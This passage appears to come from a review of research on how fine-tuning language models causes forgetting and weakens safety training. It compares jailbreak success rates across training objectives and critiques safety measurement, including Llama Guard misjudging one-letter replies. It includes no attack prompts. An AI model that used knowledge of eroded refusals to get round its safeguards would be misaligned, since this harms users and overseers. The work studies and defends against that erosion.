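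Other choices also affect forgetting. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, and anchored SFT penalises drift directly. Whatever the method, a developer has to test old abilities to know what training has damaged. With three tests, covering general knowledge, maths and refusals, Joshi and colleagues would have chosen the same settings for tool use and the bar exam as they did with all nine. A simple search procedure needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21, and lost at most 2.72 points of combined gain and retention.

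### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore unintentionally make it more willing to help with dangerous requests.

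*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including that safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, which would make it easy to disturb. This fits the earlier finding that tuned models differ most from their base models at the start of an answer. Distance from the starting model also seems to matter, since *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL divergence from that model grew, though less in larger models.

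On-policy training does not reliably protect safety. Joshi and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After science training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 21.5 to 18.0 with SFT and to 13.4 with SDFT. SDFT scored lower than SFT on this test in four of the six combinations of model and task, though it matched or beat SFT on most new-task scores.

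### A comparison of six objectives

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, set out to isolate the effect of the training objective on safety. They compared SFT and DPO with four alternatives:

- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss
- KL-regularised tuning, which penalises moving away from the starting model
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a token marking safe or unsafe behaviour before the prompt
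- inoculation prompting, which adds an open request for some unwanted behaviour to half the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request

In the main experiments, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of school maths, engineering, legal reasoning or cybersecurity, using the same LoRA settings and learning rate in every run. They then measured task performance, the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak, and agreement with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They also tested four other models on maths.

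At 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the objectives differed in how well they taught the task but hardly at all in safety. The team reports that differences in safety appeared at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where jailbreaks succeeded increasingly often against models trained with SFT and DPO. ORPO resisted jailbreaks best. After 800,000 tokens of maths, its jailbreak success rate was 8.7%, slightly lower than the 9.3% for inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved far fewer of the maths problems, 60.0% compared with 73.5% for the inoculated model.

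The methods ranked differently on the personality tests. SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting all increased agreement with the unpleasant statements at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while ORPO and KL-regularised tuning caused no significant change. Scores for truthfulness, bias and toxicity stayed largely stable under most objectives.

The jailbreak results look much weaker when averaged over all the budgets. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with margins of error of 1.0 to 1.9 points.

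| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

Outside maths, the differences are all within the margins of error. On maths, ORPO did best and KL-regularised tuning did worse than SFT. The KL result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that KL regularisation limits vulnerability. Averaging over budgets could hide a benefit that appears only late in training, but it could not by itself make KL-regularised tuning look worse than SFT.

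The data also differed between objectives. DPO and ORPO received unsafe answers as rejected examples, while SFT received no explicit safety information. This can't be the whole reason for ORPO's lead, because DPO had such examples too, but ORPO might lose its advantage without them. The DPO formula in the paper also leaves out the reference model, so the result may not apply to standard DPO. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, a fiftieth of the weight in the original anchored SFT experiments, so a stronger penalty might work better. (The printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would reward drift, but this is presumably a misprint.)

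Finally, the team used one learning rate for all the objectives and compared them after equal amounts of training instead of equal gains. ORPO learned maths more slowly at small and medium budgets, so it may have done less damage simply because it had taught the model less. The experiment gives some reason to try ORPO with safety examples, but it does not establish that the objective itself protects a model.

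### When the safety test is wrong

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that fine-tuning on harmless data can appear to make a model either safer or less safe. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA on five datasets and had another model, Llama Guard, judge the answers to 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard classed 27.0% of the smaller Qwen model's answers as unsafe before fine-tuning, 8.5% after training on maths and 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. But models trained on one-letter answers often replied to the unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

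The measured change in safety also depended on the choice of test requests. After maths training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than before on one set of requests and less safe on another. Safety tended to get worse in the first two epochs and then recover, and the team could not explain why. By their count, one epoch of the maths data is about 3.9 million tokens. The six-objective study stopped at 800,000 tokens, so it may have ended before any such recovery.

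They also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished adapter to keep its changes in line with the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. Its results also depended heavily on the settings. For the Llama model trained on maths, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% accuracy with 6.9% harmful answers. The safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful answers to 2.5% but also reduced accuracy to 49.7%, while the most accurate version scored 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers. The method was less dependable on other models, and after science training it made the larger Qwen model less accurate and less safe.
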